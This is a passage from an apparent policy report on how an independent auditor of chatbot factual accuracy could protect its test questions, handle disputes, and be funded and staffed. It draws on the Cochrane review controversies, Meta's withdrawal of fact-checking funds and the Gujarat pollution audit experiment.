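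Delayed release lets the auditor reuse questions for a while and still lets critics see everything eventually. But if the auditor waits a year, a company that received an unfair mark will have lost customers long before it can prove the mistake.

A public sample lets critics start work immediately. The auditor should draw it at random after grading, so that it can't release only its best questions. It should also release whole topics, because one question from each of the 223 topics would reveal every subject in the test. If it releases 22 topics with 220 questions, and 2% of all the reference answers are wrong, the sample will contain about four of the mistakes, and critics will have a good chance of finding some. They could not use the sample to confirm the overall error rate, since its margin of error would be about six percentage points.

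An outsider can also inspect the held-out questions, but the public must then trust two bodies instead of one, and the second may have close ties to the first. Kalkar and colleagues suggest sending disputed findings to a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original work and are paid from a separate fund. An auditor could use a similar panel for inspections and let companies nominate some of the candidates, but not make the final selection.

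The best policy is probably to combine the last three options. The auditor would publish about a tenth of the topics with the results, let an outsider inspect the rest, and release held-out questions as it retires them. It would then need to replace only about 220 questions per round. It should retire a question early if it sees signs that the question has leaked.

### The mask review

Cochrane published its updated review of masks and other physical measures on 30 January 2023. FactCheck.org's *What the Cochrane Review Says About Masks For COVID-19* reports that twelve of the trials compared medical or surgical masks with no masks, and that only two of those took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. The abstract, in Cochrane's *Do physical measures such as hand-washing or wearing masks stop or slow...*, concluded that community mask-wearing "probably makes little or no difference" to confirmed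 flu or COVID-19. The review rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate. Its best estimate was a 1% increase in infections, with a range of uncertainty from a 28% reduction to a 42% increase. The plain-language summary began by saying that the reviewers were uncertain whether masks helped.

Many people took the review to mean that masks don't work. The lead author, Tom Jefferson, seemed to agree when he told an interviewer that there was "just no evidence" that they made any difference. The New York Times columnist Bret Stephens then quoted him in a widely read article against mask mandates.

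On 10 March, the same newspaper ran an essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who argued that masks do work. Karla Soares-Weiser, editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, responded that day with Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023). She called "masks don't work" an "inaccurate and misleading interpretation". The trials had tested whether encouraging people to wear masks slowed the spread of viruses, and the results were inconclusive. In the community trial given the most weight, only 42.3% of the mask group wore masks, compared with 13.3% of the other group. She apologised for the wording of the summary and said Cochrane was talking to the review's authors about changing the summary and abstract.

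The authors objected that Cochrane had not consulted them. Thirteen days later, *Still Open Season on Scientists* (2023), in Jefferson's newsletter Trust the Evidence, complained that the promised talks had not begun and that the apology was Cochrane's, not the authors'. Sensible Medicine's *The Cochrane Mask Fiasco* quotes Jefferson as saying he had "little workable notice" of the statement. UnHerd published extracts from internal emails in an article hostile to Soares-Weiser and Tufekci. In one email, Cochrane told the authors that it had hoped to inform them first but the newspaper had "blindsided" it. In another, Michael Brown, the editor who approved the review, agreed that the proposed changes would make the summary clearer but wrote that Cochrane had suggested them only because of "intense media coverage and criticism".

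In June 2024, Cochrane announced that it was no longer seeking changes to the review. After talks with the authors, it had decided that new wording would not affect the review's scientific integrity, and the text that Soares-Weiser had apologised for stayed as it was.

Soares-Weiser was right about the evidence. A result that allows for a 28% reduction in infections cannot show that masks are useless, and the epidemiologist Benjamin Cowling told FactCheck.org that nobody would call a reduction of that size little or no difference. If Cochrane had stayed silent, Jefferson's remark would also have remained the best-known account of the review. Scientific American's *What Went Wrong with a Highly Publicized COVID Mask Analysis?* criticised Cochrane more fundamentally, for ignoring evidence from studies other than randomised trials.

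The authors also had a good case. Several experts told FactCheck.org that the review had no notable flaws, and Cochrane's own guidance recommends the word "probably" for evidence of moderate certainty. According to UnHerd, the update used the same language as the 2020 version, and Brown said that Cochrane's staff, not the authors, had written the summary. Cochrane's apology made it look as if the authors had made a mistake. The head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wrongly told Congress that Cochrane had retracted the review.

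Cochrane could have corrected the misreading on 10 March without promising to change the text. Because it made that promise, it seemed for 15 months to disown a review it had published.

### Headlines and spokespeople

The Cochrane review's wording on masks had two avoidable faults. It referred to "wearing masks" when most of the trials had tested encouragement to wear them. It also described the same result on flu-like illness in two ways. The abstract said masks "probably" made little or no difference, while the summary said they "may" make little or none, and Cochrane uses these words for different levels of certainty. An accuracy auditor should give each level of certainty one phrase and use it everywhere, including in press releases.

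The auditor also has to distinguish evidence that accuracy has not changed from a test too imprecise to detect a change. Suppose a chatbot's error rate was 16% in spring and 15% in autumn, each with a margin of error of two points. The true change could be anything from a fall of nearly four points to a rise of nearly two. The headline "Chatbot no more accurate than in spring" would therefore be misleading, while "Test too small to show whether chatbot improved" would be correct. Before publication, the auditor could show its headline to a dozen people outside the organisation and ask what they conclude from it. If several draw a false conclusion, it should rewrite the headline.

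The auditor should name two people who may speak for it about a finding, such as its head and the person who led the test. Other staff could talk about their work and even disagree in public, but they should make clear that they speak for themselves. The head should show any statement about a published finding to the team that ran the test at least a day before releasing it. The team should be able to comment on the statement but not block it, since one of its members may have caused the misunderstanding it addresses.

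Corrections also need publicity. According to The Disinformation Chronicle's *After Throwing Scientists Under the Bus for a Media Smearing, Cochrane Backtracks*, which took the authors' side, no media outlet reported the June 2024 decision. An auditor that withdraws a criticism should tell every journalist who received the original.

### An update that Cochrane abandoned

Cochrane's *Exercise as treatment for adults with chronic fatigue syndrome* tested how the organization handles complaints. According to the review, exercise probably reduces fatigue by the end of treatment, but the long-term benefits and the risk of serious side effects are uncertain. Many patients with the condition, also called ME/CFS, say exercise makes them worse. Cochrane once planned to withdraw the review, a decision the review's authors called "disproportionate and poorly justified", according to Reuters.

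Cochrane published an amended version of the review in 2019. Soares-Weiser acknowledged that the review's research question and methods dated from 2002, and promised a full update with advice from an independent group, which Bastian later led. In October 2023, the patients' forum Science for ME sent Cochrane five formal complaints about the delay and related failures. Cochrane responded 16 months later, according to Candish's *Cochrane responds to our 2023 complaints* (2025).

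By then, Cochrane had dropped the update. Cochrane's *Update on 'Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome'* (December 2024) cited a lack of new research and resources, and said Cochrane would not consider letters to individual staff. Cochrane had lost much of its British funding. But Science for ME's *2023 Open Letter, complaints, petition updates regarding Cochrane* (2024) pointed out that the new team had submitted a draft protocol almost two years earlier, and that the advisory group never received it.

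By January 2025, more than 14,000 people had signed a petition to withdraw the old review. Cochrane told Retraction Watch that it had stopped withdrawing reviews merely for being out of date, and that none of the requests met its criteria for retraction (*Thousands demand withdrawal of review article recommending exercise therapy*, 2025). Bastian thought the review had severe problems but agreed that it did not meet the new threshold. This part of Cochrane's position is reasonable, because withdrawing findings in response to petitions would encourage more petitions.

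Cochrane's change to the review's date is much harder to defend. Bastian's *Six Months Later* (2025), on Absolutely Maybe, reports that Cochrane added an editorial note and reissued the unchanged review as a 2024 version, although its evidence went back to 2014. A Wikipedia page then described it as "updated in 2024". Cochrane later rewrote the note twice and removed the earlier versions. Since 2023, it has also let authors decide whether to answer criticism of their reviews. Bastian is a party to this dispute, but anyone can check the dates.

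An accuracy auditor can avoid much of this by giving every finding an expiry date, as in the sample protocol. Expired findings would stay online, clearly labelled, so nobody would have to prove misconduct to get an old result marked as old. Someone outside the original team should decide each complaint within a fixed period, such as 30 working days, and publish the reasons.

### Report tiers and the right of reply

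Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the body that oversees evaluators, while the public gets a structured statement of the result, its boundary and its limits. This suits evaluations that use a company's secrets. An auditor that tests public products has fewer secrets to protect, so it can publish much more, in three tiers:

- A public statement of one page, with the error rate, its margin, its certainty grade, the product and the test dates.
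- A full public report, with the protocol, any changes to it, the results by subject, the sample questions with their answers and marks, the worst errors and the company's reply.
- A confidential annex, with the held-out questions, the accounts used for testing and any information that the company supplied in confidence. Only the outside inspector and the body that oversees the auditor would see all of it.

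The public report should list each item in the annex and explain why it is there, because the annex could otherwise be used to hide embarrassing results.

EFCSN requires members to offer a right of reply, when appropriate and possible, to anyone they seriously criticise. Companies can find real mistakes, as OpenAI did in Full Fact's trial. But a company that can delay a report until it is satisfied has a veto in practice, even without the kind of contract that limits what some AI evaluators may publish. A rule could prevent this:

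The auditor must send each company its results ten working days before publication. The company may submit evidence of errors and a reply of up to 500 words, which the auditor must publish with the report. If an error is proven, the auditor must correct the results of every product it affects and list the corrections. Objections must not delay publication. If a dispute remains, the auditor must publish the finding, mark it as disputed and refer it to an outside panel. If the company fixes its product after the test, the auditor must add a dated note but must not change the result.

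A company can't properly dispute a mark under this rule without seeing the question, but if the auditor shows it every answer marked wrong, the company learns the hardest held-out questions. Kalkar and colleagues suggest secure "data vaults", in which evaluators can study a company's secrets without copying them. The auditor could protect its own questions in a similar way, by letting two of the company's employees read the disputed ones in a supervised room, without phones or notes. The employees would still remember some questions, so the auditor should retire every one they see.

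## Paying for the auditor

Whoever pays an accuracy auditor can harm it by rewarding lenient findings, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, or by ceasing to pay, as Meta did with American fact-checkers in 2025. An auditor can guard against leniency by refusing money from AI companies, but it then has fewer possible replacements if it loses a funder.

### Fact-checkers and Meta

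Meta pays fact-checking organisations to check posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In January 2025 it announced that it would end this programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. It began testing the notes in March and closed the American programme three weeks later, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). The fact-checkers had about three months from the announcement to replace Meta's funding.

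The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 of the network's members, shows the effect worldwide. Meta supplied an average of 45.5% of a member's revenue in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025. The fall in Meta's share understates the fall in its payments, because losing the payments also reduces total revenue. An organisation with exactly these shares and no change in its other income would have lost 37% of its Meta money and 17% of its total income.

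Many members still depend on one funder. In 2025, 56.9% drew at least half their revenue from a single source, and 34.3% drew at least three quarters. 76% told the network that their finances were vulnerable or in crisis, and 38.3% had cut staff. Meta contributed to this, as did the US government when it closed its aid agency, USAID, which had supported media in many countries.

The survey leaves out organisations that had already closed. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing in 2025 after losing its revenue from Meta and TikTok. In a count for the Duke Reporters' Lab, Ryan found that more than 30 fact-checking projects stopped that year and only 10 started. Most projects survived, however, and 437 were active in June 2026, about 4% fewer than a year earlier.

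Some fact-checkers survived by finding new funders, who may bring their own problems. Meta had been the main source of income for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center. The center's founder told a webinar that it now works with government bodies and private companies, including with the police on online scams, while protecting its editorial independence (Francisco, 2026, *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*). The work on scams sounds useful, but a fact-checker that needs the police as a partner may hesitate to check what the police say.

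Meta's plans for other countries are still unclear. On 9 September 2026 it began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, and said it hoped the notes would end the need for fact-checkers there. It gave no date and left out Brazil, its largest market in the region. Fact-checking continues during the test. Meta (2026) reported that it was still evaluating whether to extend to Europe the changes it announced in January 2025. Fact-checkers in both regions must therefore plan next year's work without knowing whether Meta will pay for it. Of the 85 members that told the network how much they relied on Meta, 37.7% received more than half their 2025 revenue from it.

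A simple formula shows how long an organisation can carry on unchanged after a funder leaves, if its income had just covered its costs:

months of survival = months of costs held in reserve ÷ share of income lost

An organisation with six months of costs in reserve lasts 12 months if it loses half its income and 30 months if it loses a fifth. Limiting each funder to a fifth of the income instead of half therefore helps as much as multiplying the reserve by two and a half.

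### Cochrane's royalties

Cochrane does not accept money from companies with a financial interest in the subjects it reviews. It sells access to its evidence instead. Cochrane's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 shows income of £10.5 million, of which £7.0 million, or 67%, came from royalties on the Cochrane Library, which Wiley publishes. Cochrane spent £10.6 million that year.

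Royalties help keep Cochrane independent of drug companies, but they conflict with its aim of making every review free as soon as it appears. Reviews now become free after 12 months, though more than three billion people can read them immediately, because their country pays for national access or because Cochrane gives access to poorer countries. Cochrane hopes to persuade more countries to pay, since it does not want to charge authors. To protect itself during the change, it has put £3 million, about five months of royalties, into a fund. If royalties stopped, that fund and Cochrane's free reserves would together replace them for about 13 months.

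This model would suit an accuracy auditor even less. Readers can still benefit from a medical review after a 12-month delay because it may stay useful for years. But a finding about a chatbot may be out of date within six months, so by the time the public could read it for free, it would describe a product that no longer existed.

Cochrane also depends on money that never appears in its accounts. Its review groups work inside universities and hospitals and raise their own funds, about £10 million to £15 million a year worldwide. In March 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), Britain's public funder of health research, stopped funding the UK groups. Cochrane had to do more of the editing centrally, and its output fell from 410 reviews and updates in 2023 to 280 in 2024. It attributes the fall mainly to the workload of the new central service.

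The loss could now reduce Cochrane's royalties too. Cochrane warns in its accounts that Wiley might end their contract early if Cochrane can't supply enough reviews. An auditor should therefore list everyone who supports it indirectly, such as a university that lends it offices or a newspaper that lends it staff, and work out what would happen if each stopped.

AI is making it harder to fund an organization with readers' money. At Cochrane's *Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025), the treasurer listed the impact of AI first among the financial challenges. In June 2026, the director of the IFCN told its annual conference that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). An auditor that sold subscriptions would face the same problem, because people could ask a chatbot for the auditor's findings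 instead of subscribing.

FactCheck.org has steadier funding. It belongs to the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which has an endowment from the Annenberg Foundation. FactCheck.org lost the income from its work for Meta when the American programme closed, but Meta had no control over the endowment.

### When the company chooses and pays

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies, so an agency that was stricter than its rivals risked losing the next contract. Agencies gave top ratings to securities that contained risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

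Charging the borrower was reasonable because it let everyone see the ratings, whereas an agency paid by investors has to hide its ratings from anyone who has not subscribed. An agency also has a reputation to protect, since investors should eventually ignore one whose ratings are too generous. But losing a contract reduces the agency's income immediately, while a damaged reputation may take years to do so.

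*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that point to the payments as a cause. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single rating agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that borrowers paid with one that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

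Letting an AI's maker choose which audit result to publish can bias the published results, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a chatbot gets 16% of answers wrong and the limit is 15%. An unbiased test with a standard error of one percentage point will pass it about 16% of the time by chance. If the maker hires three auditors who each run such a test, and publishes only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 40%. With five auditors, it is about 58%.

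Paying the auditor in advance solves only part of the problem. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required upfront payment, so an agency would get its fee even if the client disliked the rating. But the client could still take its next security to another agency.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a more thorough reform in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report it to the state regulator.

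The scheme already had rules against collusion. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. Yet some auditors sold reports for as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so they presumably skipped some of them. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement.

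The researchers took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the real cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
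- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Near the end, the agency also made backchecks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had falsely reported a plant as within the legal limit in 29% of audits there. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would look plausible. Such false reports were 80% less common under the new system, which would leave about 6%.

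About six months after the last audit, the plants in the new system had also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, so an honest report put them at the greatest risk.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully when the pool paid them, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. An audit body can't rely on hiring honest people if it lets the companies they judge decide whether they keep their jobs.

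The experiment is a limited guide. The researchers introduced all four changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that the bonus helped. The pool's money was raised for the study, so the experiment tested separating auditors from the plants they audited, but not a levy, under which the plants would have paid into the pool and perhaps demanded a say in running it. Pollution is also easier to measure again than a chatbot's accuracy, so backchecks of an accuracy auditor would have to use the chatbot's saved answers.

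The experiment also doubled government inspections at some plants, from about two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' longer report to their funder, describes a preliminary analysis of these plants. They received more citations for violations, but the estimated reduction in their pollution, about 0.1 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. This is a reason to pay for reliable findings before paying for more findings, though it does not prove that the inspections failed.

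### Who can cut the money

Every source of money gives someone the power to withdraw it. The main options for an accuracy auditor compare as follows:

| Source | Who can cut it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Levy set by law | Lawmakers, or the official body that approves the budget | At the next budget, or when the law changes |
| Company-funded trust | The company, by refusing to add money | When the trust runs out |
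| Joint public and industry money | Either side | At the next budget or renewal, though the other side may continue |
| Endowment | No outside funder, but bad investments can shrink it | Usually over years |
| Insurers | Each insurer | When its agreement ends, perhaps within a year |
| Philanthropy | Each donor | When its grant ends, often in one to three years |

Kalkar and colleagues explain that listed companies and stockbrokers must pay an annual fee to fund the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can take legal action if they don't. Companies therefore have to pay even if they dislike the PCAOB's work.

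Politicians still have power over an auditor funded by a levy, however. The president appoints the members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. A levy can also give companies influence if it has to be renewed. American drug companies have paid fees for the government's review of their products since 1992, but Congress must renew the fees every five years, and the drug regulator negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. An AI levy should have no expiry date, so that companies don't gain this influence.

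A company can also voluntarily give up control of the money it provides. Meta set up an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post, and initially gave the trust $130 million for six years. The trust, not Meta, holds the contracts with the Board's members, and the trustees must agree before anyone can end a member's contract. The Board does criticise Meta. In September 2026, a day after Meta announced its Latin American test, the Board urged it not to treat Community Notes as a replacement for fact-checking (The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026)).

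Meta can't take back the money it has given to the Oversight Board's trust, but the Board needs regular top-ups to continue. Its independence therefore depends on how much money the trust still holds. Members can ignore whether Meta is pleased with them when the trust can cover five years of costs, but when it can cover only six months, they will know that their next decision may affect the next payment. An auditor with a trust like this should ask for each top-up at least two years before it needs the money.

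The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle makers. Vehicle makers may want research to find less harm, while the agency may want support for its rules, so each has a reason to watch the other. Separate committees choose the research and review the results, without taking direction from the sponsors. This model is weaker when both sponsors want the same thing. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may be no stricter than the companies are, and an auditor could then lose both sources of income together.

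An endowment gives the strongest protection against a sudden funding cut, but it is expensive. An auditor that spends 4% of its endowment each year needs an endowment of 25 times its annual costs. The income also doesn't grow with the number of AI products. An endowed auditor may become complacent, or drift towards one school of thought, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone to keep funding it. Its founders should require an outside review every few years and give someone other than its own board the power to replace its leaders.

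Insurers have a commercial reason to want accurate findings, because if they cover a company against claims over its chatbot's advice, they lose money when they underestimate the chatbot's error rate. American car insurers have long paid for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. But insurers care mostly about errors that lead to claims. They could lose millions over a wrong drug dose but would usually lose nothing over a wrong election date. They are a good source of extra money for tests of medical or financial advice, but an auditor that relied on them would probably neglect civic questions.

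Philanthropy is the most realistic source of money for a new auditor because donors can act without a new law. In the IFCN survey, grants made up 46.2% of members' revenue on average, more than any other source. But foundations change their priorities, and many prefer starting new projects to maintaining old ones. A donor may also own shares in an AI company or have made a fortune from one. The auditor should publish every donor's main AI investments and refuse money from anyone whose wealth depends on a product it tests.

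### A separate fund administrator

Kalkar and colleagues propose a "fund administrator", a body that would stand between the companies and their evaluators, the independent verification organisations described earlier. It would collect compulsory fees, choose an evaluator for each job and pay for the work. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern it.

Companies would pay in advance. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, and an outside accountant would audit the fund every year. The administrator would divide the money into five accounts:

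1. The evaluations themselves.
2. A protected reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents, which neither the funders nor the original evaluators could block.
3. Grants for shared methods, training and new evaluators.
4. Public reports that combine findings.
5. Administration, security, appeals and reviews.

Evaluators would submit plans to win a job. A committee would judge the plans on quality first and compare prices only among those that were good enough. This should prevent the problem in Gujarat, where auditors competed to offer the cheapest report. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose its own evaluator.

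The auditor would be paid after completing agreed steps, such as finishing data collection or delivering the final report. It could not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The second rule matters for factual reliability because an auditor that earned $100 for each error would have a reason to count every ambiguous sentence as one. The administrator would not see the findings, because knowing them could influence which auditor it hired next.

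The plan's weak point is that the administrator would sit inside the body that licenses and oversees evaluators, although with its own governors. Kalkar and colleagues want this for efficiency, but a government that gained control of the parent body might be able to influence both an evaluator's licence and income. Giving the administrator and the parent body different appointing authorities would be safer, but would require more meetings and salaries.

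The proposal is also designed for a market with several evaluators. With a single standing auditor, the administrator would not have to choose among evaluators, so some of these tasks would be unnecessary. The administrator could instead give the auditor a fixed budget for five years and hire a different organisation to do the backchecks. This would keep the most important features of the Gujarat system, since companies would not choose who tested them and the auditor would not choose who checked its work.

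### A sample budget

The following budget uses assumed figures, not real prices. The auditor tests ten products four times a year and collects 2,300 answers from each product each round, or 92,000 answers a year. All hourly rates include taxes and overheads.

If two people each spend ten minutes on every answer, grading takes about 30,700 hours a year and costs $1.5 million at $50 an hour. The auditor could instead have AI models grade every answer and people grade a random 20%. Human grading would then take about 6,100 hours a year and cost $0.3 million.

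The cheaper method is less precise. If a product is wrong 15% of the time, its answers are independent, and people grade all 2,300 of them correctly, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points. If people grade only 460 and the auditor ignores the rest, the margin is 3.3 points. Combining the 460 human marks with AI marks on all 2,300 answers gives a margin of about 2.4 points, provided that the AI grader catches 85% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. A better AI grader would reduce the margin further.

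The budget below uses the cheaper method:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 7,000 hours at $50 | $0.35 million |
| Human grading | 20% of answers, with a third person settling disagreements over one in ten of them | $0.33 million |
| AI grading | Three models, at 10 cents a mark | $0.03 million |
| Backchecks | An outside agency re-marks 5% of all answers, with two graders at $75 an hour | $0.12 million |
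| Permanent staff | 15 people at an average of $140,000 | $2.10 million |
| Accounts with AI products, software and offices | Lump sum | $0.37 million |
| Legal advice and insurance | Lump sum | $0.20 million |
| **Running costs** | | **$3.50 million** |
| Legal reserve | $2 million, saved over five years | $0.40 million |
| Operating reserve | One year's running costs, saved over five years | $0.70 million |
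| **Total for each of the first five years** | | **$4.60 million** |

The 7,000 hours for the answer key cover the first year, and later years would be cheaper. Two researchers each spend an hour on every one of the 2,300 questions. Before each of the other three rounds, they replace 230 questions and spend ten minutes rechecking each of the remaining entries.

The permanent staff might include a head, three statisticians, three engineers, four researchers who manage the questions, two editors, a lawyer and a finance manager. They account for 60% of the running costs. Testing twice a year instead of four times would save only about $0.3 million, so once the organisation exists, frequent tests are a good use of money.

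The legal reserve would let the auditor defend a finding in court without cancelling the next round of tests. The auditor should keep it separate from the operating reserve, or managers will be tempted to spend it in a bad year. Lawsuits are common enough to plan for. They affected 20.4% of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey in 2025, up from 16.4% in 2024.

This auditor would be small compared with Cochrane but large compared with most fact-checkers. Three quarters of the IFCN's members had budgets below $500,000, so the auditor's running costs would be at least seven times theirs. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would need about $88 million to cover those costs, which is less than Meta's initial payment to the Oversight Board's trust.

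### A levy formula

AI companies should bear the cost, because they profit from the products and know more than anyone else about their risks. Kalkar and colleagues want a sliding scale that reflects the work involved, so that small companies pay less. For a product in the test, a simple version would be:

fee = *F* + (*B* − *n* × *F*) × *s*

Here *B* is the auditor's budget, *n* is the number of products, *F* is a flat fee for each product, and *s* is the product's share of all users of the tested products. The flat fee reflects the cost of a test, which is about the same for every product. The other part reflects how many people a product's errors could reach.

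If the auditor has a budget of $4.6 million and tests ten products, a flat fee of $100,000 per product raises $1 million. The companies divide the remaining $3.6 million according to each product's share of users. A company pays $1.54 million in total for a product with 40% of users and $136,000 for one with 1%. The fees always add up to exactly the budget, so the auditor has nothing to gain from testing a popular product more leniently.

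The largest company would pay a third of the budget in this example. The law could limit any company to a quarter, or $1.15 million, and divide the remaining $390,000 of the largest company's share among the others according to their users. The product with 1% of users would then pay about $142,500. A limit reduces the auditor's loss if the largest company leaves the country or delays payment during a lawsuit, but it also makes smaller companies subsidise the largest one. An auditor with a compulsory levy and a full year's reserve probably doesn't need a limit.

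The fee should not depend on a product's error rate. Charging more for inaccurate products would turn every disputed mark into a dispute about money and make the auditor look like a body that fines companies. The auditor should also keep testing companies that refuse to pay, since otherwise a company could avoid scrutiny by withholding its fee.

Companies would have to report their user numbers, and some would be tempted to undercount. The administrator could use the previous year's figures, require a senior manager to sign them and charge interest on any underpayment. The law would also need a threshold, because a start-up with a few thousand users should pay nothing, even if the auditor tests its product.

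### Paying for the first years

A new auditor will probably have to start without a levy, since no legislature has yet created one for factual accuracy. A group of foundations could fund it at first, each supplying at most 20% of the budget. They should pay five years of funding into a trust in advance, so that a donor who dislikes a finding cannot cancel the next instalment.

AI companies could contribute to the same trust only if they all used the levy formula, paid for several years at once and had no part in choosing the trustees. Even then, if only two of the ten companies joined, the others could say that the auditor worked for their rivals. The auditor should therefore accept company money only if the makers of most of the tested products pay, and should keep their combined share of its funding below half.

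If the auditor reached its target of one year's costs in reserve and then lost a donor that supplied 20% of its income, it could carry on unchanged for five years. With only two months of costs saved, it would have ten months to replace the donor.

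## Choosing and checking the people who do the work

An accuracy auditor with a secure income can still publish lenient findings if its staff own shares in the companies they test, or hope to work for them. It can also publish wrong findings if its graders are careless and nobody checks their work. For the first problem, a good starting point is Cochrane's rules on conflicts of interest (COI), which are private interests that could unduly influence someone's professional judgement. *Cochrane's plans to update its COI policy* (Tovey, Macbeth and colleagues, 2018), an editorial by Cochrane's own staff and advisers, describes the rules as stricter than those of almost all medical journals.

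### Cochrane's rules on conflicts of interest

Under Cochrane's 2014 rules, the lead author and more than half of a review's authors had to be free of relevant financial conflicts. Macbeth, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content*, set out the stricter rules that took effect on 14 October 2020:

- A company with a financial interest in the topic cannot fund or produce a review.
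- Nobody can be an author who works for such a company, or did so in the 36 months before the team registered the review's title. The same goes for anyone who owns such a company or personally holds a relevant patent.
- The first and last authors, and at least two thirds of the whole team, must have had no relevant financial conflict in the same period. Speaking fees, consultancy, travel costs and shares all count.
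- There is no minimum sum, so a train fare counts as well as a large fee.
- Authors who worked on a trial cannot decide whether the review includes it or judge its quality.
- Editors must have no such conflicts. Those already in post had until October 2025 to give them up.

Cochrane's old rules allowed a team of five to include two authors with conflicts of interest, one of whom could be the last author, who is often the most senior. The new rules allow only one, who can't be the first or last author. In a team of six, both sets of rules allow two. Teams that had started before October 2020 could keep using the old rules until 1 October 2025, when Cochrane stopped accepting new submissions under them.

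Cochrane's *Conflict of interest policy* (2025) covers the people who run the organisation. Cochrane's groups cannot take money from companies with an interest in the Cochrane Library's subjects, and nobody in a post that the policy covers can work for a maker of drugs or medical devices. Members of the Governing Board must declare any financial interest they have had in Cochrane's work in the past 10 years. Staff and core volunteers of its groups must do the same for the past 36 months.

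The exact thresholds are compromises. Foxlee (2019) told Cochrane's board in *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy Revision Project (2018-2019)* that Cochrane had set the old limit of one half arbitrarily, and that the project's advisers could not agree on two thirds. Supporters of two thirds thought it would make reviews more trustworthy. Opponents feared extra work for the review groups, and some respondents to Cochrane's survey feared losing experts. In the survey, 61% found the old rule acceptable and another 15% found it too strict.

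### Do such rules work?

Most of the evidence is about disclosure, the weakest kind of rule. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (2025), a review in the journal Research Integrity and Peer Review, covered 81 studies of policies in medical research. It concluded that disclosure policies were common, unevenly enforced and not particularly effective at reducing bias.

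Many authors do not disclose at all. Across the studies that checked journal articles, the median share with the required statement was 33.4%, with a range of 1.4% to 100%. Statements are often incomplete too. When researchers compared them with other records, mainly payments companies reported, the share that matched completely ranged from 1% to 94%.

Readers also make little use of disclosed conflicts of interest. In a survey, American obstetricians and gynaecologists said that doctors should discount claims by researchers with conflicts, but they did not do so themselves in a randomised experiment. A trial with French general practitioners also found no effect of disclosure on their confidence in a study's conclusions. This is understandable, because a reader who learns that an author received $5,000 cannot know how much to adjust the result.

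Organisations may also collect declarations without deciding what to do with them. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* examined 54 policies in manuals for writing medical guidelines. All 54 covered disclosure, but only 35 covered how to manage a conflict. Even Cochrane's review groups differed in how rigorously they applied the rules, according to its own audit, which Tovey and colleagues describe. The audit also found that published declarations could differ significantly from those in Cochrane's internal system.

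Czajkowski and Olsson (2025), in *Conflicts of interest and industry funding declared in systematic reviews of interventions*, looked at reviews of treatments for six common conditions. At least one author declared a personal financial conflict in half of the Cochrane reviews from 2019 (11 of 22), compared with 16% of reviews in other journals. This does not show that Cochrane was more biased, because its rules at the time allowed a minority of authors to have conflicts, and its authors may have declared them more fully. In the 124 reviews from China, no author declared one, which may reflect disclosure habits as much as a lack of financial ties.

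None of this tests Cochrane's bans, because hardly anyone has studied rules other than disclosure. The case for a ban therefore rests on reasoning. A ban removes the payment, whereas disclosure leaves readers to correct for any bias the payment causes. An accuracy auditor should publish its staff's interests but rely mainly on bans.

### Rules for an accuracy auditor

| Tie to an AI company | Rule |
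|---|---|
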